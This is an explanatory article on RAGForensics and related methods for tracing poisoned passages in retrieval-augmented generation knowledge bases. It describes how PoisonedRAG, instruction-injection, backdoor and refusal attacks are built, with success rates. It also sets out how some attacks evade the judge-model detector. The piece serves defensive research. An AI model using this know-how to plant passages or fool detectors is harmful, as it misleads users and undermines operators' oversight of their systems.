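# RAGForensics: tracing the knowledge-base passages that poisoned a RAG answer

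## How planted passages change a RAG answer, and what tracing them requires

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question from passages fetched from a collection of documents, called a knowledge base. Anyone who can add text to the knowledge base can plant passages that change the answer to a chosen question. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced RAGForensics, a method for finding these passages, in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* at the ACM Web Conference in Sydney. The search starts from a wrong answer that a user has reported, and its purpose is to let the operator delete the planted passages and find out how they got in.

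### Retrieval, then generation

On its own, a language model can draw only on its training data, so it lacks recent facts. It also sometimes generates false information. A RAG system therefore connects the model to a knowledge base of thousands or millions of short texts, called passages, from sources such as Wikipedia, news sites or a company's internal documents.

First, a component called the retriever turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares this embedding with the embedding of every passage, usually by dot product or cosine similarity, and returns the K passages that score highest, the "top-K". K is 5 in most of the experiments described here.

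Generation follows. The model receives the question and the K passages, along with standing instructions to answer from those passages. If D is the knowledge base, q the question and R(q, K, D) the top-K passages for it, the output is

O = LLM(q, R(q, K, D)).

Suppose someone asks who the CEO of OpenAI is. A knowledge base built from Wikipedia contains a passage that names Sam Altman as CEO since 2019. The retriever ranks this passage near the top, and the model answers "Sam Altman". *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same question to illustrate its attack. Without changing the model, the retriever or the question, the attacker adds a passage about a surprise change of leadership in which Tim Cook leaves Apple to run OpenAI, and the model now answers "Tim Cook".

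### What a poisoned passage has to do

Researchers call "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" the target question, "Tim Cook" the target answer, and the planted text a poisoned passage. They call every other passage benign. An attacker can plant a poisoned passage without breaking into any system, by editing a Wikipedia page or putting up a website that the operator's crawler will collect. An insider can add a page to a company wiki. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that attackers could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, far more than they would need.

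A poisoned passage has to meet two conditions. It must rank among the top-K passages for the target question, or the model never receives it, and it must lead the model to the target answer. These conditions can conflict, since a passage that merely repeats the question will rank very high but contains no answer. PoisonedRAG therefore joins two pieces of text, one to meet each condition. A language model writes the piece that induces the answer, a few sentences (about 30 words in total) that present the target answer as fact. The attacker tests each draft on a model and asks for another if it fails. On average, fewer than three attempts were enough.

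The part of the passage that gets it retrieved depends on what the attacker knows. In the black-box version, the attacker has no access to the retriever and puts the target question in front of the false claim so that the passage closely resembles the question. In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which anyone can get if the operator uses a publicly released retriever, and adjusts the wording to bring the passage's embedding closer to the question's.

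Tests of each piece alone support the idea that one gets the passage retrieved and the other produces the false answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, planting only copies of the question produced the target answer 3% of the time, although the retriever fetched them every time. Planting only the false claims produced it 69% of the time, because the retriever missed about half of them. Passages that combined the two produced it 97% of the time. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the false claims ranked high enough to be retrieved without the question attached and produced the target answer every time, so the retrieval piece matters more for some questions than for others.

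These percentages are attack success rates (ASR), the share of target questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer:

ASR = (1/|Q|) · Σᵢ 1[oᵢ matches tᵢ]

Here Q is the set of target questions, oᵢ is the system's answer to question i, tᵢ is the target answer, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For each question set, Zou and colleagues planted five passages for each of 100 target questions. They measured the following rates with Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model.

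| Question set | Passages in the knowledge base | ASR, black-box | ASR, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% | 94% |
| MS-MARCO (Bing queries) | 8,841,823 | 91% | 90% |

A large knowledge base gave almost no protection. In a test on 21 million passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, the black-box attack still succeeded for 94% to 100% of the questions. Five planted passages are enough because they compete only with the few benign passages that closely match the same question.

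The set-up does favor the attacker, though, because with five planted passages and K also at 5, the poisoned passages fill nearly the whole context. When Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five passages were poisoned, the ASR rose with that number and became very high above three. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that 13 attacks did well on the standard question sets but much worse on expanded versions. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, limited the attacker to one short passage, tried several attacks on eight models from four vendors, and found that success also depended strongly on the model.

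The way researchers count successes can also overstate them. Zou and colleagues score an attack as successful if the target answer appears anywhere in the output, even if the output mentions the answer only to reject it. When they checked by hand, they got similar figures, within five percentage points for the black-box attack on Natural Questions. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) repeated the attack with a single planted passage per question and found a much wider gap. On HotpotQA, 60 of 100 answers from a small Llama model contained the target answer, but a second model classified only 35 as endorsing it and nine more as uncertain. The rates above 90% therefore apply to an attacker who can fill the context. A single passage succeeds less often, though a third of questions is still a lot.

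The exact attack success rate (ASR) matters less for tracing than for prevention. Tracing begins only after an attack has succeeded, so the ASR affects how often an operator needs a tracing tool but has little effect on whether the tool finds the right passages.

### Tracing a failure back to its data

Zou and colleagues thought it impractical to have someone read the retrieved passages whenever the system gets an answer wrong, because this takes time and systems make mistakes for many reasons other than an attack. RAGForensics is, roughly, an attempt to automate that reading.

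Traceback, or working backwards from a failure to the data that caused it, came from research on neural networks. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) studied attackers who add bad examples to a network's training data so that it later misreads certain inputs. For instance, an image classifier might mistake a stop sign with a yellow sticker for a speed limit sign. They argued that tracing is useful because new attacks keep breaking defenses, and an operator who can identify the bad data can drop its supplier or fix the vulnerability that let it in. They compared this to network security, where investigators trace a flood of malicious traffic to its source.

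The method from Shan and colleagues needs one misclassified input and the wrong label the network gave it. It sorts the training examples into two clusters according to how each example would shift the network's parameters, which it estimates from gradients (the slopes that determine which way training adjusts each parameter). It then fine-tunes the network to forget one cluster and replays the attack. If the attack works at least as well as before, the forgotten cluster was innocent, and the method sets it aside. It repeats this on the remaining examples until it can remove no more. Across six kinds of attack on image recognition and malware detection, at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. Shan and colleagues emphasize the first figure because a false positive in a forensic tool can lead to a false accusation.

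These methods do not transfer directly to RAG. They need the network's parameters, both to compute gradients and to make the network forget, and many operators use models from companies that do not release the parameters. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same team as RAGForensics, gives the example of a University of Mississippi campus assistant that runs on OpenAI's embedding model and GPT-3.5. Open models would not solve the problem either, because a poisoned passage is never used in training and so does not change the parameters of the retriever or the language model. It has an effect only while the system is answering a question.

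Removing something and checking whether the failure persists does carry over to RAG, where the test takes little compute because deleting a passage requires no retraining. It also makes sense to examine passages one at a time, since PoisonedRAG builds each passage to produce the target answer on its own. Shan and colleagues had to work with clusters because one bad training example usually has very little effect by itself.

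### What each side knows

Zhang, Liu and colleagues assume a strong attacker, who knows every text in the knowledge base and has direct access to the parameters of both the retriever and the model. PoisonedRAG assumes a much weaker attacker, who can neither read the knowledge base nor query the model. Assuming a strong attacker is the right way to test a security tool, since an attacker with fewer advantages should be no harder to catch.

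The defender is the operator of the RAG system, who can read and delete any passage but can only query the retriever and the model. The operator does not know how the attacker wrote the poisoned passages or how many there are. The operator starts with user reports, each containing a question and the wrong answer the system gave, called the reported answer below. Zhang, Liu and colleagues consider such reports realistic because products such as ChatGPT already have a feedback button.

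Tracing depends on users reporting wrong answers. People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, and someone who believes that Tim Cook runs OpenAI will not report that answer as wrong, so an attack that fools everyone never reaches the tracing system. The reports must also be honest, a condition that *Who Taught the Lie?* states explicitly. If a user reported a correct answer as wrong, a search for passages that support it would lead to benign ones. Even an honest report may have nothing to do with poisoning, because the model may have learned something false in training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues check for this by removing the suspect passages and asking the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, they attribute it to the model.

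### The goal, and why the direct routes fail

Stated in words, the task is to find a set of passages whose removal stops the system from giving the reported answers. In symbols, with Q now the set of reported questions, tᵢ the reported answer to question qᵢ, and P the set of passages to remove, the operator wants to

minimize over P ⊆ D: (1/|Q|) · Σᵢ 1[LLM(qᵢ, R(qᵢ, K, D∖P)) matches tᵢ]

where D∖P is the knowledge base without the passages in P. This is the ASR formula again, applied to the reported questions after the clean-up. Its ideal value is zero.

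The formula doesn't penalize the loss of benign passages, so an operator could bring its value to zero, or close to it, by deleting the entire knowledge base. Zhang, Liu and colleagues warn that too many false positives would damage the system's ordinary answers, and they separately measure how often the method flags benign passages. A good solution is therefore a P that is small as well as effective.

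Gradient descent, a common way to solve minimization problems, would fail here even with access to the parameters. A passage is either in the top-K or not, and an answer either matches or doesn't, so the quantity being minimized changes in jumps and gives no gradient to follow. An operator who worked around this would still have to compute a gradient for every passage in the knowledge base.

Checking every passage individually is too expensive and too inaccurate. For Natural Questions, it would take about 2.7 million model calls for each report. Even a checker that wrongly flagged only one benign passage in a thousand would flag about 2,700 of them in order to catch five poisoned ones. Deleting only the top five passages isn't enough either, because if an attacker planted twenty, the remaining fifteen can move up the ranking.

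A poisoned passage works only if it ranks near the top for the target question. The user's report contains that question, so the operator can narrow the search by running it through the same retriever, which returns a short list of passages to check. RAGForensics begins with this step.

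## How RAGForensics searches and judges passages

The retriever returns the top-K passages for the reported question, and a language model, called the judge model, assesses whether each one pushes towards the reported answer. RAGForensics removes the flagged passages, the next ones in the ranking take their place, and the judge model assesses those too.

### The search loop

Zhang, Liu and colleagues present the procedure as Algorithm 1. For a question q with reported answer t, it starts with two empty sets, Cp for passages the judge model labels poisoned and Cb for those it labels benign.

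1. Retrieve the K highest-ranked passages for q, leaving out everything in Cp.
2. Show the judge model q, t and one of these passages at a time. Put the passage in Cp if the reply contains the "yes" label, and in Cb otherwise.
3. If Cb holds fewer than K passages, return to step 1. Otherwise stop and output Cp.

If there are several reports, the algorithm runs once for each and combines the flagged passages at the end. Each run starts from the complete knowledge base, so the order of the reports doesn't matter. During the search, "removing" a passage only excludes it from retrieval, so the operator can read the flagged passages before deleting anything.

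RAGForensics must use the RAG system's own retriever, because only that retriever's ranking shows which passages reached the answering model. The judge model can differ from the model that gave the wrong answer, although Zhang, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for both by default.

### The judging prompt

The prompt gives the judge model the question, one passage and the reported answer. Using only this information, the model must decide whether the passage "tries to induce you to generate an answer consistent with the provided response", even if that answer is correct. It must give a short explanation and then a yes or no label. The prompt ends with "Let's think step by step", a common way to get a model to reason before answering.

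RAGForensics searches for false information without having its judge model assess what is true. Zhang, Liu and colleagues give two reasons. They want the model to concentrate on whether the passage influences the answer, and they worry that a model trained to avoid harmful or false content will react to that content and neglect the task. A third reason is that a model relying on its memory could reject a true passage about a recent event or accept a false one.

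The prompt therefore detects support for an answer rather than malice, so an honest but mistaken passage gets the same label as a planted one. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in which Google's AI Overviews suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because the retrieved text included a joke from Reddit. A judge model following this prompt should flag the joke because it supported the answer, even though nobody had planted it to attack Google. The label can help an operator stop the bad advice, but it doesn't prove that the person who wrote the joke was an attacker.

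Because the prompt doesn't take into account whether a passage is true, an attacker could also use false reports to get benign passages deleted. *Who Taught the Lie?* describes this as a weakness of both RAGForensics and the paper's own method, RAGOrigin, and recommends that a person verify the results.

### A worked example

Suppose K is 3, the question is "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the reported answer is "Tim Cook". The retriever ranks the closest passages in this order, with p for poisoned and b for benign:

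p1, p2, b1, p3, p4, b2, b3, p5

If the judge model makes no mistakes, the search takes three rounds.

| Round | Passages retrieved | Newly flagged | Benign passages found so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p1, p2, b1 | p1, p2 | b1 |
| 2 | b1, p3, p4 | p3, p4 | b1 |
| 3 | b1, b2, b3 | none | b1, b2, b3 |

RAGForensics calls the judge model nine times, including three times on b1, and finds p1 to p4. The loop then stops before the judge model has checked p5, which stays in the knowledge base.

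Passage p5 is now harmless for this exact question because it ranks fourth and the answering model receives only three passages. It could become harmful again if the operator raises K, switches retrievers or deletes one of the three benign passages above it. A user might also word the question so that p5 ranks higher.

RAGOrigin searches further down the ranking. It gives the answering model successive blocks of K passages until only half of the blocks reproduce the wrong answer, then scores each passage in those blocks. If the first two blocks here produced "Tim Cook", RAGOrigin would have to test at least four blocks, including the third, which contains p5.

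The amount of computation RAGForensics needs depends on how many passages it flags, and hardly at all on the size of the knowledge base. In the standard test, where poisoned passages fill all five top retrieval results, a judge model that makes no mistakes needs two rounds and ten calls. In *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran RAGForensics with three small open models as judges and measured between 5 and 17 seconds per question. Using a machine with eight GPUs, Zhang, Xin and colleagues reported that RAGOrigin takes about two seconds and costs no more than $0.0004 per report, and that RAGForensics is similar.

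### What the stopping rule implies

*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes the loop as repeating until the judge model labels all the top-K passages benign. Algorithm 1 in the RAGForensics paper instead counts benign passages until there are K of them. The two descriptions agree if the judge model always gives the same passage the same label. The argument for this and the consequences below are inferences from the pseudocode, not results that Zhang, Liu and colleagues report.

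A passage in Cb stays in the knowledge base, and its rank can only improve as the loop removes passages above it, so it appears in every later top-K. Cb can therefore reach K passages only in a round where the judge model labels every retrieved passage benign. If the loop flags F passages, it examines exactly F + K different passages, or seven in the example. Storing the labels would avoid the two repeat calls on b1.

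Storing them would also prevent another error. Suppose the judge model labels b1 benign in round 1 and poisoned in round 2. The passage is then in both the benign and poisoned sets, so retrieval leaves it out but it still counts towards K. The loop can therefore stop while the new top-K contains a passage that the judge model has never examined.

Missed poisoned passages are a more serious problem, because they count towards K too. Suppose the judge model misses p2 and p3:

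- Round 1 flags p1 and puts p2 and b1 in Cb.
- Round 2 retrieves p2, b1 and p3. The judge model labels all three benign, and the loop stops.

After six calls, the search has found one of the five poisoned passages. It never reached p4, which a judge model without errors would have caught, and two of the three passages that the answering model now receives are poisoned. Algorithm 1 treats any reply without the "yes" label as benign, including a refusal or a badly formatted answer, so an unusable reply about a poisoned passage has the same effect as wrongly judging it benign.

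Wrongly flagging a benign passage makes the search longer. If the judge model had flagged b3 in round 3, the next round would have retrieved p5 and could have caught it, but b3 would have been lost. An operator who worries mainly about leaving poisoned passages behind might therefore prefer a judge model that flags too much, provided someone reviews the flagged passages before deleting any.

### Errors that did not come from poisoning

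Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute an error to the answering model if it persists after they remove the flagged passages. This works if the traceback found all the poison that matters, but the check relies on the judge model to flag that poison, so it can miss the judge model's mistakes. In the example where the judge model missed p2 and p3, the system would probably return "Tim Cook" again, and the operator would blame the answering model while four poisoned passages remained in the knowledge base.

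Refusal attacks plant passages that make the system decline to answer. In tests on Natural Questions, Zhang, Xin and colleagues removed every passage RAGForensics flagged, but four such attacks still succeeded for 68% to 93% of the questions. The check would have wrongly attributed all of these failures to the model.

The result is least informative when the judge model flags nothing. Asking the question again then sends the same passages to the same model, so the answer will probably repeat whether or not there was an attack. If the judge model flags something and the error persists, it remains unclear whether there was an attack. If the error disappears, the removed passages probably contributed to it, but they may have been honest mistakes.

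*Who Taught the Lie?* proposes a different check, in which the operator asks the model the question without any passages. If the model still gives the reported answer, the error probably comes from the model. Zhang, Xin and colleagues collected 100 wrong answers per dataset that arose without any attack, and this check identified 97% of them. It takes one extra query and does not depend on the traceback, so an operator can run it before the search begins.

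The 97% covers only errors known to be free of poisoning, so it doesn't show how often the check would dismiss a real attack. That could happen if the attacker promotes a falsehood that the model would give even without the passages. It could also happen with refusal attacks, since a model with no passages may decline to answer a question about a company's internal documents because it lacks the information. The check also can't recognize a wrong answer caused by a passage that is mistaken but not malicious, because the model may answer correctly without that passage.

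Still, comparing the model's answers with and without the retrieved passages is the better first test for an attack that states a particular falsehood. If the model answers "Sam Altman" without passages and "Tim Cook" with them, the retrieved text probably changed the answer, even if the judge model has flagged nothing.

### Measuring influence instead of asking about it

RAGForensics asks a model for its opinion of each passage. Other methods change the set of passages in the prompt and measure what happens to the output. Let C be the passages in the prompt, and let v(S) be the probability that the model gives the reported answer when it receives only the passages in S. Wang and colleagues compare several ways to score a passage i, including these:

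- **Single text:** v({i}), the probability of the answer with this passage alone.
- **Leave-one-out:** v(C) − v(C∖{i}), the drop in probability when this passage is missing.
- **Shapley value:** the average increase in v when passage i joins the prompt, taken over every order in which the passages could be added.

These scores can disagree completely. The table shows an example in which the prompt contains p1, p2 and b1 and, for simplicity, every probability is 0 or 1. It lists the score of p1, which is also the score of p2. The benign passage, b1, scores 0 throughout.

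| Situation | Single text | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either p1 or p2 is enough to produce the answer | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| The answer appears only when both are present | 0 | 1 | ½ |

Leave-one-out fails in the first situation because removing p1 leaves p2, which has the same effect. PoisonedRAG creates this situation by planting several passages that each support the target answer. When Wang and colleagues retrieved 50 passages per question, five of them planted by PoisonedRAG, leave-one-out found 24% of the planted passages on Natural Questions, while the single-text score found 87%.

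RAGForensics resembles the single-text score because its judge model is given one passage at a time. This suits PoisonedRAG but is a weakness if an attacker splits the attack across passages. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one passage states that Bob's favorite phrase is "Pwned!" and another instructs the model to output Bob's favorite phrase. Neither passage alone is enough to produce "Pwned!", so a judge model could reasonably label at least one of them benign.

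Shapley values handle both situations but require many model calls. TracLLM reduces the number by scoring passages in groups. It keeps the highest-scoring groups, splits them in half and repeats until each group contains one passage. It also averages only the largest increases for each group, because a passage may have an effect only when a particular other passage is already present. The operator must choose in advance how many passages TracLLM returns, whereas RAGForensics gives a yes or no for each passage.

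In the same tests, TracLLM found 89% of the planted passages on Natural Questions, 80% on HotpotQA and 79% on MS-MARCO. It took 96 to 144 seconds per question. The single-text score was only two or three percentage points behind on each dataset and took about two seconds, so the more elaborate search gained little against this attack.

ContextCite, an earlier method, records the answer's probability for many random subsets of the passages. It then fits a linear model to these results and scores each passage by its weight. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out by reusing calculations, using smaller models and doing fewer runs. Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested both on Natural Questions against nine attacks, including the four refusal attacks.

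| Method | Passages classified correctly | Benign passages wrongly flagged | Poisoned passages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 64–76% | 24–36% | 24–36% |
| AttriBoT | 53–69% | 30–47% | 33–52% |

These are poor results for a tool that decides what to delete. Zhang, Xin and colleagues blame relying on a single measure of contribution. AttriBoT's results are probably also partly due to leave-one-out working poorly when several passages are interchangeable. ContextCite did better in tests by Wang and colleagues, finding 83% of the PoisonedRAG passages on Natural Questions, but they ran it with 500 random subsets instead of its usual 64. Both methods produce scores rather than labels, so their error rates depend on the chosen cut-off.

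Measurement has an advantage over asking a model, because it tests the answering model's behavior. Wang and colleagues also tried asking a model to cite the passages behind its own output. This found 74% of the PoisonedRAG passages on Natural Questions. When attackers had hidden direct instructions in long documents, it found only 16% to 22% of the malicious passages, while the single-text score found at least 77%. RAGForensics asks about one passage at a time, which is easier than picking a few out of a long prompt, but it too depends on how a model reads text that an attacker wrote.

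However, these methods examine only the passages that were in the prompt. So does RAGCharacter, the method in *Needle-in-RAG*, which hides passages and then shorter pieces of text to find the words responsible for an answer. In the worked example, all of these methods would examine p1, p2 and b1 but miss p3 and p4. To find those, the operator would have to remove p1 and p2, retrieve again and repeat the measurement, which is effectively the RAGForensics loop with a different test.

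## How accurate it is, and which attacks it misses

RAGForensics catches nearly every poisoned passage when the attacker plants a specific false answer, but it misses most of them when the attacker wants the system to refuse to answer. Both findings come from its own developers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues reported the high accuracy in the paper that introduced the method, and Zhang, Xin and colleagues reported the failures in September 2025 after testing it against more attacks.

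### Three measures

Every passage that the judge model labels falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are poisoned passages that it flags, and false negatives (FN) are poisoned passages that it misses. True negatives (TN) are benign passages that it leaves alone, and false positives (FP) are benign ones that it wrongly flags. The tests report three rates:

- Detection accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
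- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- False negative rate = FN / (FN + TP)

### The original experiments

Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran three attacks on each of three question sets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. Two were the black-box and white-box versions of PoisonedRAG. The third, instruction injection, keeps the copy of the question that gets a passage retrieved but replaces the false claim with a command to give the target answer. For each attack and question set, they collected 50 questions on which the attack had succeeded. They planted five passages per question, set K to 5 and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge model.

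Across the nine combinations, RAGForensics had an accuracy of at least 97.4%, a false positive rate of at most 2.7% and a false negative rate of at most 3.2%. On Natural Questions, it missed none of the PoisonedRAG passages.

These percentages come from small samples. Fifty questions with five planted passages each make 250 poisoned passages, and there are about 250 benign ones because each search stops after labeling five passages benign. Each missed poisoned passage therefore adds 0.4 percentage points to the false negative rate, and every false negative rate in the results is a multiple of 0.4%. For black-box PoisonedRAG on HotpotQA, the counts inferred from the published rates and the stopping rule are 243 poisoned passages caught and 7 missed, with 243 benign passages left alone and 6 wrongly flagged. In total, 486 of 499 labels are correct, or 97.4%.

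The false positive rate therefore does not apply to the whole knowledge base. Deleting 2.7% of MS-MARCO would remove about 239,000 passages, whereas the search seems to have wrongly flagged about seven across 50 reports. The sample is also small, so even with no misses in 50 questions, the true share of questions with a miss could be as high as 6% (at 95% confidence).

### Comparison with six other methods

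Zhang, Liu and colleagues had no established tracing methods for RAG to compare RAGForensics against, so they adapted six from related work. Two of them use perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, and flag passages that score above a cut-off set from 1,000 randomly chosen passages. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three question sets.

| Method | What gets a passage flagged | PoisonedRAG | Instruction injection |
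|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | The judge model answers yes | 97.4–99.6% | 98.2–99.6% |
| Explanation | The answering model names it as a source of the wrong answer | 83.4–91.2% | 99.1–100% |
| Poison Forensics, adapted | It belongs to the cluster that reproduces the wrong answer | 66.6–83.1% | 97.8–100% |
| Response keywords | The model's reply to this passage alone shares keywords with the wrong answer | 76.6–84.9% | 53.8–69.6% |
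| Text keywords | The passage itself shares keywords with the wrong answer | 40.2–85.4% | 73.7–87.5% |
| Perplexity, lower cut-off | It is more surprising than 90% of the sample | 16.7–68.2% | 28.6–64.1% |
| Perplexity, higher cut-off | It is more surprising than the whole sample | 0–69.5% | 15.6–86.2% |

Perplexity is a poor way to detect the poisoned passages because a language model wrote the false claims, and they read like ordinary prose. On Natural Questions, both perplexity cut-offs missed every poisoned passage.

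On instruction injection, asking the answering model to name its sources did slightly better than RAGForensics on Natural Questions (100% against 99.6%) and HotpotQA (99.1% against 98.2%), as did the adapted version of Poison Forensics. On PoisonedRAG, however, asking the model for its sources missed between 17% and 33% of the planted passages. One likely reason is that all five planted passages make the same claim, so the model can explain its answer without naming each of them. RAGForensics avoids this problem by asking about each passage separately.

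### More passages and other judge models

Zhang, Liu and colleagues then raised the number of planted passages from 5 to up to 40 per question. This tests the search loop better, because 40 passages cannot all fit in the top five, so RAGForensics has to keep removing passages and retrieving more. Its performance stayed about the same on all three question sets.

Changing the judge model had a larger effect, and a bigger model was not reliably better. With GPT-4o, the false negative rate for instruction injection on MS-MARCO rose from zero to 7.6% (19 of 250 passages). With GPT-4-turbo, the false positive rate for the same attack on Natural Questions rose from 0.4% to 5.0%. Small open models can do worse. Chen and colleagues used three of them as judges and report detection rates of 84.7% to 99.0% against PoisonedRAG.

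### Attacks designed against the judge model

An attacker who knows how RAGForensics works can write passages to fool its judge model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried two ways to do this with each of their three attacks. In one, the attacker adds a sentence claiming that the passage will lead the model to the correct answer. In the other, the attacker adds the correct answer to the passage, hoping the judge model will mistake the passage for a benign one.

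Neither worked, as accuracy stayed between 96.4% and 100% and the highest false negative rate was 4.7%. The passages still had to contain something that produced the false answer, which is what the judging model is prompted to look for. Without a defense, the modified attacks succeeded on 40% to 98% of questions, so most of them remained dangerous.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues concluded that RAGForensics "remains robust against these powerful attacks", but their evidence is limited. Both attacks add a fixed kind of text to passages that RAGForensics already caught, and neither tests drafts on the judge model and keeps those that escape detection. In every case, the attacker was still trying to plant a specific answer.

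### The retest on nine attacks

*Who Taught the Lie?* tested RAGForensics on a wider range of attacks and on two more question sets: BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, and SQuAD, whose questions come from Wikipedia articles. Zhang, Xin and colleagues used a different retriever, E5, and collected 100 successful attacks for each combination. They kept K at 5, with five planted passages per question.

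Five of the nine attacks try to make the system give a specific answer: the two versions of PoisonedRAG, prompt injection, HijackRAG and LIAR, which optimizes its passages for both the retriever and the answering model. RAGForensics performed about as well against these as in the earlier tests. Its accuracy on Natural Questions and HotpotQA was between 95% and 99%, and it missed at most 1% of the poisoned passages. With the flagged passages removed, these attacks succeeded on at most 5% of questions in each of the five question sets.

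Users will rarely word a question exactly as the attacker did, so Zhang, Xin and colleagues also tested paraphrased versions of the Natural Questions queries. Accuracy on the same five attacks was 97% to 99%. Switching the retriever to Contriever or the answering model to GPT-4o also made little difference.

The other four attacks, Jamming, BadRAG, Phantom and AgentPoison, can make a system refuse to answer, though some were built to do more. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) classes Phantom and AgentPoison as backdoor attacks, in which the retriever returns the poisoned passages only when a question contains a chosen trigger. For the retest, Zhang, Xin and colleagues gave all four attacks the same target answer, a sentence declining to provide false or misleading information.

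| Refusal attack | Poisoned passages missed, Natural Questions | Poisoned passages missed, HotpotQA | ASR after clean-up, five question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | 61% | 84% | 55–89% |
| BadRAG | 79% | 77% | 69–92% |
| Phantom | 79% | 87% | 74–97% |
| AgentPoison | 80% | 54% | 56–97% |

RAGForensics wrongly flagged at most 4% of benign passages in these tests, so an operator who checked only the passages it deleted would not notice a problem. Paraphrasing the questions did not help. RAGForensics still missed 71% to 79% of the poisoned passages on Natural Questions.

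The RAGForensics paper's claim of robustness therefore holds for attacks that plant a specific answer, but not for refusal attacks that predate it. Jamming, Phantom and BadRAG all date from 2024, and the paper cites all three.

### Why refusal attacks get through

Zhang, Xin and colleagues blame the instructions that these attacks put inside their passages, which mislead the judge model into calling the passages benign.

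This is probably only part of the explanation, because the prompt injection attack in the same retest also relies on instructions, yet RAGForensics classified 98% to 99% of the passages correctly. The difference may be in what the instructions tell the judge model to do. A model that follows a command to name Tim Cook can still give a label, but one that follows a command to refuse may not, and the search would then count the passage as benign. This mechanism is an inference from the pseudocode.

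Zhang, Xin and colleagues tried to disguise poisoned passages by appending a relevant benign text, a poisoned text aimed at a different question, or a string of characters optimized to confuse RAGForensics. On Natural Questions, all three additions made the refusal attacks easier for RAGForensics to catch. For Jamming, the false negative rate fell from 61% to 20% when the passages also carried text aimed at another question. The extra text may weaken the effect of the attack's instruction on the judge model.

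Appended text can also make tracing less accurate. When HijackRAG passages carried an additional benign text, RAGForensics's accuracy fell from 97% to 85%, and it missed 13% of the poisoned passages. This was its worst result on Natural Questions for any attack that plants a specific answer.

The response-keyword method, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues adapted from a defense called RobustRAG, can find refusal passages. It gives the answering model one passage at a time and compares the reply with the reported answer. If a passage makes the model refuse, the reply matches the reported refusal, so the same instruction that defeats the judge model reveals the passage. The method classified 96% to 100% of passages correctly for all four refusal attacks on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but only 63% to 95% for attacks that plant a specific answer. An operator could run both this method and the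 judge model and have a person review the passages where they disagree, although nobody in these papers tested the combination.

### RAGOrigin

The remedy that Zhang, Xin and colleagues propose is RAGOrigin, which does not ask a model for a verdict. After its wider search of the ranking, it gives every candidate passage u three scores:

- **Embedding similarity, ES(u):** how close the passage's embedding is to the question's, according to the RAG system's own retriever.
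- **Semantic correlation, SC(u):** how well a language model can predict the words of the question after reading the passage.
- **Generation influence, GC(u):** how well that model can predict the reported answer after reading the passage and the question.

The last two are average log probabilities per token (a token is a word or part of a word). For a reported answer t made up of n tokens,

GC(u) = (1/n) · Σⱼ log P(tⱼ | u, q, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁).

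Computing this requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. RAGOrigin uses an open model as a stand-in, Llama-3.1-8B by default, and worked about as well with a model of half a billion parameters.

The three scores have different scales, so RAGOrigin standardizes each one by subtracting its mean over the candidate passages and dividing by its standard deviation. The responsibility score is the average of the three results:

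RS(u) = [z(ES(u)) + z(SC(u)) + z(GC(u))] / 3

Finally, the K-means algorithm divides the passages into two clusters by responsibility score, and RAGOrigin flags the cluster with the higher average. The operator doesn't have to choose a cut-off or know how many passages the attacker planted.

Under this method, an instruction to refuse should raise a passage's score because it makes the reported refusal more likely. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, RAGOrigin classified 97% to 100% of passages correctly for all nine attacks. It wrongly flagged at most 3% of benign passages and missed almost no poisoned ones. After clean-up, the attack success rate was zero for every refusal attack on all five question sets and at most 1% for the other attacks.

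The wider search mattered more than combining the scores. Each score alone gave an accuracy of at least 89% on Natural Questions. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues restricted RAGOrigin to the top K passages, accuracy fell as low as 20%, for the Phantom attack. The method needs benign passages for comparison because it splits the passages into two clusters and treats one as benign. If all five retrieved passages are poisoned, it will label some of them benign.

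K-means clustering returns two clusters whether or not there was an attack, so RAGOrigin will normally flag something even when every candidate passage is benign. Asking the model the question without any passages first would screen out many such cases.

RAGOrigin also stayed accurate against attacks designed to defeat it. Its accuracy on Natural Questions was at least 97% with any of the three kinds of appended text. Zhang, Xin and colleagues also wrote instructions aimed at the exact prompt that RAGOrigin uses to measure influence. These lowered the influence score, but the other two scores stayed high and accuracy was at least 99%.

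### Newer tests and untested attacks

The later tests by other groups do not show whether a newer judge model would resist refusal attacks. Chen and colleagues tested only PoisonedRAG, with small judge models. Cui and Liu tested five attacks but no refusal attacks. They measured how precisely each method locates the planted words within a passage.

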